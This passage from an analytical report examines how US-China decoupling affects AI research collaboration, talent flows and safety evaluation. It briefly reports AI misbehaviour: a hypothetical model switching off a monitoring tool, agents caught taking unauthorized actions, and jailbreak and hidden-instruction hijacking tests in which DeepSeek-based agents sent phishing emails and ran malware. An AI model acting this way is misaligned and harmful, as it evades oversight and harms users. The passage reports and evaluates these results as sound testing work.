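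The restrictions may still have turned a slow relative decline into an actual fall. ASPI thinks that Western policies are having an effect and notes that the downturn coincided with the China Initiative. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pandemic began only a year after ASPI's peak and, by ASPI's account, China's collaborations had been shifting quickly towards a wider range of countries since 2016, two years before the initiative. Papers also appear some time after researchers decide to write them, and Marginson expected data up to 2020 to still largely reflect "previous trends in less divided times". The delay is shorter in AI, where conferences publish within months, but a partnership that ended in 2018 could still have left papers to be published later.

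A fair test would compare the years after 2018 with the earlier trend, because the gap would probably have widened somewhat anyway. Gallo and colleagues have data for only three years after 2018, and the pandemic disrupted two of them. Their data also end before the CHIPS and Science Act, the ban on exporting advanced chips to China and the NeurIPS dispute. Their study is therefore good evidence that the separation has deeper causes than research security, but it can hardly be used to measure how much the current rules have added. Comparisons between researchers who were more and less exposed to investigations come closer to measuring that.

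The joint US-China AI papers that are becoming scarcer may be among the better ones. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) found in *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* that joint work between the two countries has greater impact. But bibliometric studies usually measure impact by citations, and strong researchers may find it easier to attract partners abroad.

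### Where AI researchers work

Co-authorship statistics classify papers by where their authors work. If a Chinese doctoral student in Boston writes a paper with an American professor there, it counts as an American paper. If the student then takes a job in Beijing and they keep working together, their new papers count as international collaborations. Migration can therefore raise the number of joint papers as well as lower it. It also brings people from both countries into contact, even when no joint paper appears in the data.

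Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025. About 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. Three years earlier, the shares were 27% and 46%. Ma and Yang define a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree. By that definition, 57% of the authors came from China and 13% from the United States.

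Of the Chinese-educated authors, 69% work in China. This group makes up about 39% of the whole sample and roughly 95% of the sampled authors working in China, so a Chinese laboratory probably has very few researchers who studied elsewhere. American laboratories are much more mixed, and the proportion of their researchers with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. For every American-educated researcher in China, there were 30 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio compares where people work, but IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* misreports it as a count of researchers moving from the United States to China.

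Most Chinese AI researchers who had already settled in the United States have stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 authors from NeurIPS 2019 who had studied in China and worked in America. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The ten include Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. The main change has been in how many younger researchers come to the United States. The size of that change is less certain, since Sheehan and Zhuang put the American share of NeurIPS authors in 2022 at 42%, while Ma and Yang put it at 46%.

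The Hoover Institution (2026) examined the 356 researchers who wrote the Chinese company DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that over half had never held a position outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States returned to China. However, this sample can't show how common returning is among US-trained Chinese researchers, because a Chinese company's author lists mostly leave out those who took jobs at companies such as Google.

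Recent visa restrictions and cuts to research funding may hardly show in the Carnegie figures yet, because many of the authors decided where to study years ago. The number of researchers with posts in both the US and China may be a more sensitive indicator. These researchers can bring students and data together without anyone having to move. A 2022 analysis for Nature, cited by Scientific American, found that the number of researchers with both US and Chinese affiliations fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021. However, the analysis covered all of science, not just AI, and the pandemic may have contributed to the fall.

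### AI safety and AI ethics

Figures for AI as a whole may not apply to every subfield. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compared five subfields using 106,622 papers from leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, and found that international collaboration was more concentrated in machine learning than in the other four. Safety and ethics were not among the five, so judging their separation requires other data.

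In AI safety, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers, and it was still ahead in 2022. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Their result is only partly reassuring because it is a count, and a country that publishes as much as China is likely to rank high on any list of partners. Nobody seems to have calculated a z-score for safety research, which could well show the same shortfall as AI in general.

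Newer figures are available on which countries produce AI safety papers, but apparently not on how often those countries collaborate on them. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, with data to the end of 2023, ranks the United States first and China second, followed by the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada. The field grew especially fast in 2023 but remained a tiny part of AI research. In an earlier ETO analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, 58% of the most cited safety articles had American authors and 20% had Chinese authors. Chinese authors are less common in safety research than in AI research overall, so Americans have fewer potential Chinese partners in safety research. But ETO included only articles with an English title or abstract, so it must have missed some Chinese work.

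By contrast, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) argues that joint research on AI governance intensified while official cooperation broke down. It is an argument in the style of a student contest entry rather than a bibliometric study.

 It was a runner-up in an annual essay contest, and only a count of joint governance papers could confirm it.

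A second division, between safety researchers and ethics researchers, would exist without any geopolitical rivalry. Safety researchers work on problems such as deceptive or uncontrollable AI systems, while ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and the harm that AI already does. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then analysed the 4,564 researchers who had written at least two of the selected papers. About 83% of collaborations were within the same group, compared with about half expected by chance for two groups of similar size.

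This figure probably overstates the gap. Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of authors as mixed because those authors' papers contain keywords from both fields. Yet the percentages they report (83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics) fit together exactly if the calculation has only two groups, so they seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field.

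Roytburg and Miller also tested how often chains of co-authors connect safety researchers with ethics researchers. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random and left the network unchanged, so the barrier is real but moderate. They stress that the connection depends on few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of that dependence is a feature of the co-authorship network as a whole. The study doesn't sort authors by country, so it doesn't show whether the people who connect safety with ethics also connect the United States with China.

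## What losing foreign collaborators does to research

A fall in joint papers doesn't necessarily make research worse, because scientists who lose a foreign partner may do equally good work with someone else. Economists and political scientists have tested whether they do, mostly with data from medicine and the natural sciences. Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of losing foreign collaborators on AI safety or AI ethics research, so any estimate for those fields has to start from other sciences and allow for how AI research differs.

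### How to estimate the loss

The main studies use difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed over the same period. In an invented example, scientists who work with China publish 10 papers a year before a new restriction and 8 a year after it. Some of that drop may have come from a funding cut or a pandemic that slowed everyone down, so the researchers also look at similar scientists whom the restriction didn't affect. If that comparison group went from 10 papers a year to 9.5, the estimated effect of the restriction is a loss of 1.5 papers a year, which is the exposed group's drop of 2 minus the comparison group's drop of 0.5.

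This method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the restriction. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years. If the exposed scientists were already falling behind, researchers would mistake an older trend for an effect of the restriction. The estimate would also be wrong if something else affected only the exposed group at about the same time. China's pandemic policies are an obvious concern for any study that continues past 2019.

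### Scientists in the United States

On 20 August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, wrote to universities about foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the agency's investigations had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to the much larger group of scientists with Chinese collaborators, most of whom were never investigated.

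The exposed group was 35,140 senior life scientists in the United States who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 scientists who had collaborated abroad, but not with China. After 2018, the exposed scientists' output of biomedical papers fell by only about 2% relative to the comparison group, but citations to those papers fell by about 10%.

For each year from 2015 to 2018, an exposed scientist's papers had collected 384 citations on average, compared with 147 for each year from 2019 to 2021. The drop is largely because newer papers have had less time to attract citations, so it is best read alongside the comparison group's drop, from 114 to 48. The exposed scientists kept about 38% of their earlier level and the comparison group kept 42%, a relative loss of roughly 9% before any statistical adjustment.

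The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money or had more US-China collaboration, which makes Covid a less convincing explanation. Other scientists don't seem to have filled the gap, because the most affected fields also grew more slowly in both countries, compared with 48 other countries. The drop in citations is harder to interpret because, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, the papers may have become worse or other researchers may have become less willing to cite them.

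Scientists can also become less productive without losing a collaborator. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, compares 45,177 researchers in the United States whose names suggested Chinese ethnicity with 228,139 others who had similar careers. It uses data up to 2019 and treats 2016 as the start of the tensions. The first group's output fell by about 8% relative to the others, and its members became 10% more likely to stop publishing.

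The drop was about as large among those who had no Chinese co-authors, grants or former addresses and had never cited research from China, so the loss of Chinese partners can't explain their decline. Flynn and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to a chilling effect, but they also suggest that ethnically Chinese professors may have suffered more from a shortage of Chinese doctoral students. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and the fall was steeper among graduates of top universities. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead of staying in China. The 8% is therefore an estimate of how much the tensions harmed these researchers, rather than of the value of foreign co-authors.

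### Researchers in China

In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared two groups of researchers in China: 23,662 who had relied heavily on American co-authors and had no European ones, and 17,858 who had relied on Europeans and had no American ones. China's pandemic rules should have affected both groups similarly, although travel to Europe and to America may not have been equally difficult.

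After the United States launched the China Initiative in 2018, the first group's yearly citations fell by 6% and its papers in top journals by about 9%, relative to the second group's. Its total number of papers barely changed. These Chinese researchers replaced their American partners with about as many co-authors from outside the United States, but the new co-authors had a lower average h-index, a measure that combines productivity and citations (a scientist with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each).

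Losing an American co-author also reduced Chinese researchers' output by more than the American's share of the work. For papers in top journals, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the loss was about four times that share. If four authors contributed equally to a paper, for example, losing the one American would reduce the others' output by about a whole paper, not a quarter of one. The loss was greatest for the most successful Chinese researchers, for those in fields that the United States dominated, and for those whose American co-author had played a leading part.

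The effect on Chinese science as a whole is less certain. Aghion and colleagues roughly estimate that Chinese researchers, who published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021, would have published 72,000 without the China Initiative, but that the total number of Chinese papers fell by only 4%. They attribute the entire decline in papers with American co-authors after 2018 to American policy, so 12,000 lost papers is probably an overestimate. Chinese output in top journals continued to grow despite the loss. Li and Wang, using a similar study design, also found harm to Chinese researchers, but considerably less.

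Flynn and colleagues found no significant decline among researchers in China. This is less of a contradiction than it appears, because they selected people who had cited a lot of American research, whether or not they had ever worked with an American. Their data also end only a year after the China Initiative began, and many projects take longer than that. Most likely, Chinese researchers could manage while reading somewhat less American research, at least for a few years, but had more trouble replacing a good American colleague.

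### What happened after 1914

During the First World War, scientists lost foreign co-authors, and foreign journals reached them very late. Organizers cancelled international conferences or admitted scientists from only one side. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted their colleagues from Germany and the other Central Powers. The boycott cut them off from German scientists, who had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war.

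In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured how World War I affected research, using papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930 and lists of the world's university scientists. The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. To find out whether this reduced productivity, they compared fields that had depended on the enemy's best research with fields that had depended on research at home. After 1914, for example, the output of American biochemists, who had relied on work from the other camp, fell by about 30% relative to that of American biologists, who had relied on American work.

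War service doesn't seem to explain these results. They held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom were developing weapons, and the scientists who had depended on foreign research didn't die at an unusual rate. Losing access to the very best work did the most harm. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign papers lost at least twice as much productivity as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%.

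The 30% is a poor forecast for today because the current separation is far milder. Flynn and colleagues used a similar citation measure, with British papers as the comparison, and found that Chinese teams cited recent American papers about 10% less after 2016, far short of the 85%. The First World War is better evidence of which researchers suffer when contact breaks down, and how.

### How research loses knowledge

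Difference-in-differences estimates the total loss and can't neatly divide it among causes, but the studies offer some clues. The most direct cause is that researchers lose people, skills and equipment. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, several of whom had depended on laboratories and machines in China. Many had recruited good doctoral students through their Chinese partners. Several were changing their research topics, and two thought they had done their best work with colleagues in China.

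Researchers also hear about foreign results later, or never. After 1914, scientists seem to have cited fewer new enemy papers mostly because they didn't know about them. If they had been refusing to cite the enemy out of patriotism, they should also have stopped citing its older papers, but Iaria and colleagues found no disproportionate fall in citations to pre-war research. Flynn and colleagues make a similar argument about China, where citations to recent American papers of the highest impact fell especially sharply. The argument is good but not conclusive, because a recent paper is easier to leave out than a classic that every reviewer knows.

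A third loss is new combinations of ideas. After 1914, the titles of papers from the two camps became less alike, which suggests that their research was heading in different directions. This made science more varied in one sense, but the scientists who had depended on the other camp introduced fewer new scientific terms, such as "isotope" or "hormone", and fewer of their new terms later appeared in patents. They also produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations.

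None of these studies measured duplicated work, but two countries that don't share results might pay for the same experiment twice. In March 2026, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab and chair of a new Chinese standards group, proposed exploring whether countries could recognize each other's evaluation results, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Mutual recognition could spare countries from repeating each other's tests, but it would require a lot of trust.

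The loss of outside criticism is even harder to measure, because nobody can count the mistakes that a missing colleague would have caught. An American team might use a test for deceptive AI for years without noticing that it also flags ordinary politeness in Chinese, a flaw that a Chinese co-author could quickly point out. Domestic critics catch many errors too, but they are more likely to share the team's training and assumptions.

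### What carries over to AI risk

Jia and colleagues studied life scientists. The other two modern studies include computer science but leave out the social sciences and humanities, where much of AI ethics research is done. They can therefore support cautious conclusions about technical AI safety but provide very little evidence about AI ethics.

In some ways AI safety should suffer less than the sciences in these studies. Researchers post many AI papers online as preprints, before peer review, so a team in Shanghai can read a new paper from California on the day it appears. Researchers can also share models across borders. When DeepSeek openly released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, American researchers could download and study it without a Chinese partner. AI safety experiments may need a lot of computing power, but they seldom depend on a specialized machine that only one foreign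 laboratory owns.

But researchers don't necessarily read the papers they can access. Iaria and colleagues point out that the difficulty today is picking out the important papers from the millions that appear each year. Colleagues and students help by telling each other what is worth reading. Chinese teams were citing less American research between 2016 and 2019, even though the internet had long since made foreign papers easy to find. Delays in noticing foreign work may matter more in AI than in most sciences, because a safety result about one generation of models can be out of date when the next one appears.

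Losing foreign collaborators probably harms AI safety research more where important knowledge is never published. AI companies keep many of their training methods and internal tests secret. Some skills, such as getting a model to reveal an ability it normally doesn't show, are probably easier to learn by working next to someone who has them. And if a company discovers that its model switched off a monitoring tool during a test but tells nobody, a company in another country may make the same mistake a few months later.

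Decoupling is not the only cause of this secrecy. A Chinese AI company would hardly share its training methods with an American professor even if relations between the two countries were excellent, and American companies keep secrets from each other. Decoupling mainly stops informal exchange between academics, or between company researchers at conferences, about things like failed experiments and unreliable benchmarks. Such information is useful but seldom makes a publishable paper.

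The total loss also depends on how many researchers had foreign partners. If 10% of American AI safety researchers have Chinese co-authors and lose 10% of their citations, the field loses 1% of its total, assuming these researchers are cited as often as everyone else. In the sample of Jia and colleagues, scientists with Chinese partners received more than three times as many citations as the comparison group, and at that ratio the field would lose nearly 3%. Both 10% figures are assumptions for AI safety, but the example shows how a clear loss for some researchers can have a small effect on their field's total.

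Chinese safety researchers probably have more to lose than American ones. Americans have written most of the highly cited articles in AI safety, and Aghion and colleagues found the greatest damage in fields that the United States dominated. All these studies, however, measure losses in papers and citations. A study that corrects a popular but misleading safety test might attract few citations and still prevent a serious accident, so the effect on knowledge of AI risk could be larger or smaller than the loss in citations.

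### Can separate research make up for it?

China already has a substantial AI safety community. In the six months before May 2024, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety and governance organization, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of them. Concordia AI's report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), describes research on making language models forget dangerous information, on the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and on whether models seek power. More recent Chinese papers cover safer protein models and the risk that AI agents will copy themselves, according to AI Safety in China.

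Such growth makes Chinese researchers less dependent on foreign partners, but a count of papers can't show whether the same research would have been better with an American co-author. It might have been, because Aghion and colleagues found that the researchers they studied kept up the quantity of their work more easily than its quality. A young, fast-growing field may also have few senior people at home who can replace an experienced foreign colleague.

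Chinese safety research helps people elsewhere only if they read it. Flynn and colleagues found that American teams did not cite Chinese research any less after 2016, with British teams as the comparison. But citations had little room to fall, because Chinese research received less than 2% of the references in American and British papers between 2011 and 2019. In the same period, about a fifth of the references in papers by Chinese teams went to American research. These figures cover science and engineering in general, and Chinese research has improved a lot since. There seems to be no similar count for AI safety, so it is unclear whether American safety researchers follow what their Chinese counterparts publish.

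Separate programmes could also have an advantage over joint ones, because they may use different methods. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes elsewhere. If an American and a Chinese programme each have a 20% chance of overlooking a certain danger, and their methods are fully independent, the chance that both overlook it is 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they use the same method and it has a blind spot that hides the danger from both, the chance stays at 20%. Close collaboration can make researchers think alike, so some distance between the programmes may be useful.

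However, the 4% is useful only if the programmes share their findings. If the Chinese programme discovers the danger and keeps quiet, the Americans still have a 20% chance of missing it. The two programmes may not be very independent either, since they can read the same papers and often study similar models. They also don't need to decouple to work independently. The American and British institutes ran their own tests of Claude in 2024 before comparing results, and rivals could do the same without building anything together. The value of independent methods is therefore a much stronger reason to coordinate than to cut off contact.

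## Safety evaluation in separate systems

Even if rivals agree to compare results, their tests for the same danger may have little in common. Evaluators have to choose a risk, write tasks that would reveal it, get access to a model, try to draw out its best performance, score the result, and decide what the score means. To test whether a model could help with cyberattacks, for example, they might build a mock company network, give the model a hacker's tools, let it try to break in ten times, and count its successes. Then they have to judge whether it would do as well against a real company, whose security staff would try to stop it.

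Separation hardly affects the steps that evaluators can copy from published papers. Getting access to the model can be much harder, and so can convincing a foreign government that the score was reported honestly.

### Which risks each side looks for

Evaluators mostly find the dangers they look for. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is a good indication of what Chinese evaluators will look for. TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, and the Carnegie Endowment considers it the country's most influential AI standards body. It works on the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and has issued a new version every year since 2024. Carnegie described the 2025 version as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

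The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its use, and secondary effects on society, such as lost jobs. An evaluator in London would recognize many of them. TC260 warns in the preface that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that people may be unable to predict or control where it goes. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, the framework also covers AI systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and seek power. In the same article, Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and prioritize them differently.

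Other entries have no obvious American equivalent. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (OhmyNews, 2026), a Korean commentary, cites illegal content that threatens the state's ideological security, "cognitive warfare", and the loss of cultural diversity. TC260 also classifies supply shortages caused by other countries' export controls as a risk inherent in AI. The commentary contrasts this list with the debate in the US Congress, which concentrates on how powerful models are. The comparison is a little unfair, since it sets a broad technical guide against a few legislative proposals, and many Americans also study privacy, fraud and bias. But the priorities do differ, and this affects which tests companies run. A Chinese company that has to keep its model from producing politically forbidden answers will need tests for that.

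The framework is guidance that companies don't have to follow, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising them, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes how testing under the framework should work. Companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators carry out reviews and spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator, said China urgently needs routine professional tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and tests of how strong models' safeguards are. The American and British institutes have tested safeguards since at least 2024, so foreign experience could help in this area.

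The obvious Chinese partner for such an exchange is the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes since February 2025. Unlike the British institute, it is a network of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. Its members have a lot of expertise, but a foreign institute seeking a joint test may have to work out which member would run it and who could approve it. The association doesn't appear to have published a joint test with any foreign institute.

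### The institute network and its joint tests

The other institutes founded their own network in November 2024. China is not on UK AISI's list of members, which consists of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits the word "safety", but it describes the members' joint work up to then, which had mostly been developing common ways to measure AI systems.

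After their first joint test, of Llama 3.1 in 2024, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes turned to a problem that no institute could easily solve alone. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) examined whether a test's results depend on its language. Participants tested two models that anyone can download, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people also reviewed them.

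The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the automatic grading was also more accurate in some languages than in others. This makes it seriously difficult to compare results across countries. In a hypothetical case, a model gives harmful answers to 20% of the prompts in both English and Telugu, and the grader detects 90% of the harmful answers in English but only 60% in Telugu. If the grader makes no other mistakes, it will report a failure rate of 18% in English and 12% in Telugu. The model will look safer in Telugu although it is equally dangerous in both languages. If an Indian and a British institute exchanged only their final scores, they would not notice the grading error.

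Translation can cause similar errors. A prompt about stealing someone's Social Security number makes little sense to a Kenyan, and a literal translation would test the model's knowledge of American paperwork, so the prompt needs a local equivalent. The exercise included Mandarin and Cantonese even though no Chinese institute took part. Singapore's institute helped lead it and has many Mandarin speakers, so the translations may well have been good. But Singaporeans know less than people in mainland China about the scams and slang that a model would encounter there.

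In July 2025 the network published early results from a test of AI agents. The test covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and were more interested in problems with the tests than in the models' scores. An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, so one institute might pass it for the final result while another fails it for a step along the way.

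The language and agent exercises are good evidence that countries need to agree on details before they can compare scores, but weak evidence about how dangerous any current model is.

Nine of the network's ten members took part in both exercises. The United States did not, although it had helped lead the test of Llama and is home to most of the companies whose models the others want to test. Two major AI powers, China and the United States, are therefore missing from this work. According to UK AISI, the network has since met in Seoul and published a document on good evaluation practice. Chinese evaluators can read it and adopt the parts they like without becoming members, but they have no say in what counts as good practice.

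### Getting access to the model

American evaluators can download many Chinese models besides DeepSeek's R1, because the developers publish the weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model responds. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet, but not to customers in China. OpenAI began blocking traffic from China to its programming interface in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms in China.

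These companies limit access to keep out commercial rivals and people who might misuse their models, but the limits also keep out safety testers. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Chinese institutes don't have the developers' permission to test these models, so they have to rely on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Western governments publish. They can test American models with public weights, such as Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss, but Chen's warning wasn't about those models.

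In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off its allies as well. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and was only for selected partners who used it to defend computer systems. On the afternoon of 12 June the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script to detect the cutoff and recorded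 losing access less than five hours after the letter arrived.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. If it is right, though, the order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for something that a freely available Chinese model could also do.

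On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) confirms that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter. Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

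The order made no exception for safety testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI found both extraordinarily strong. A foreign institute couldn't have checked that during those weeks. Chatham House argues that restrictions on foreign institutes and allies weaken the evidence that countries would need in a shared crisis. It is hard to say how much testing the order prevented, because no institute seems to have announced having to abandon an evaluation. The clearest case is the European Union. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, but the order took that access away days later. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September.

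By then the British institute had lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September without first letting the institute test it. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called this a first for a major model. In a letter that month, the institute wrote that Anthropic had said no organization outside the United States had access to the model. Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had cleared them. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier, so it had not lost all access.

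In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him warning that a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he had worked closely with the US government to keep that access.

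Excluding the British institute means losing a valuable tester. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says it has more overall capacity than CAISI. In August 2026, its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorized actions. If Washington can exclude its closest ally from a model for a month, it seems very unlikely to give a Chinese institute access.

The United States also has an argument for restricting access. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network that depends on early access to American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. This is a stronger reason for the United States to do its own tests first than to keep the results from allies, who have to decide whether to let the same models into their hospitals and power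 grids.

### Drawing out a model's best performance

A model may fail a dangerous task because it is incapable of it, or because the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it the wrong tools, or stopped it too early. Evaluators call the effort to avoid such mistakes "elicitation." If it fails, they may declare a model safe when a more patient criminal could still get it to do the task.

Evaluating a model's safety is much easier with the developer's help. Anthropic, for example, has promised to send technical staff to work with US government evaluators and provide computing power for their tests. American scientists testing a Chinese model, or Chinese scientists testing an American one, would usually not have this help.

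CAISI dealt with this problem in its test of DeepSeek V4 by running the model on advanced Nvidia chips in the cloud with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. It also repeated a test that DeepSeek had run, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result. This shows that the model was running properly, but not that CAISI got the best out of it as an agent, because answering a science question is very different from breaking into a computer over many steps.

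In its agent tests, CAISI let the model use up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) on some tasks and half a million on others, with an adjustment for the different kinds of tokens. A poorer institute might set the limit at 100,000. If the model usually needs 300,000 to find a weakness in a program, that institute would wrongly conclude that the model can't find one. Export controls on chips could therefore make Chinese safety tests less reliable by limiting computing power, even though the rules have nothing to do with testing.

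Test results also vary by chance, because a model may succeed at a task in one attempt and fail in the next. In April 2026 the British institute found that a preview of Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The standard 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 7% to 65%, so the true success rate could easily differ from 30%. If a second institute made ten more attempts under the same conditions and also had three successes, the combined interval would narrow to about 12% to 54%. That is still wide, but two countries could gain this precision without designing a new test, as long as both have access to the model.

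### An American test of Chinese models

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, released at the end of September 2025, is the best-known example of a government testing a rival country's models. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes how CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

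BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that when testers used tricks to get past the models' safeguards (jailbreaking), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, where someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow such instructions, and in the simulations they sent phishing emails and ran malware.

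The gap of 94% to 8% is too wide to be an accident of a few prompts. The factor of 12 is harder to interpret without the underlying rates, because a rise from 1% to 12% is a different problem from a rise from 8% to 96%. In a paper about R1 that *Nature* published two weeks earlier, DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and higher with the company's filters. Companies that download the weights don't get those filters, so testing the weights alone is realistic for them but may make DeepSeek's own app look less safe than it is.

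In the press release from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the evaluation as one of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His comments don't make the measurements wrong, but the Commerce Department also has the job of promoting American AI, so a Chinese reader has good reason to wonder whether it would have published the opposite result as prominently.

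The evaluation also tested for political censorship, and DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions four times as often as the American models did. CAISI later applied an expanded version of this test to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and hardly any in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who worked only in English would have missed most of the effect. CAISI warns that these scores aren't directly comparable with those in the first DeepSeek report because the questions had changed, so even a single institute can have trouble comparing its results from one year to the next.

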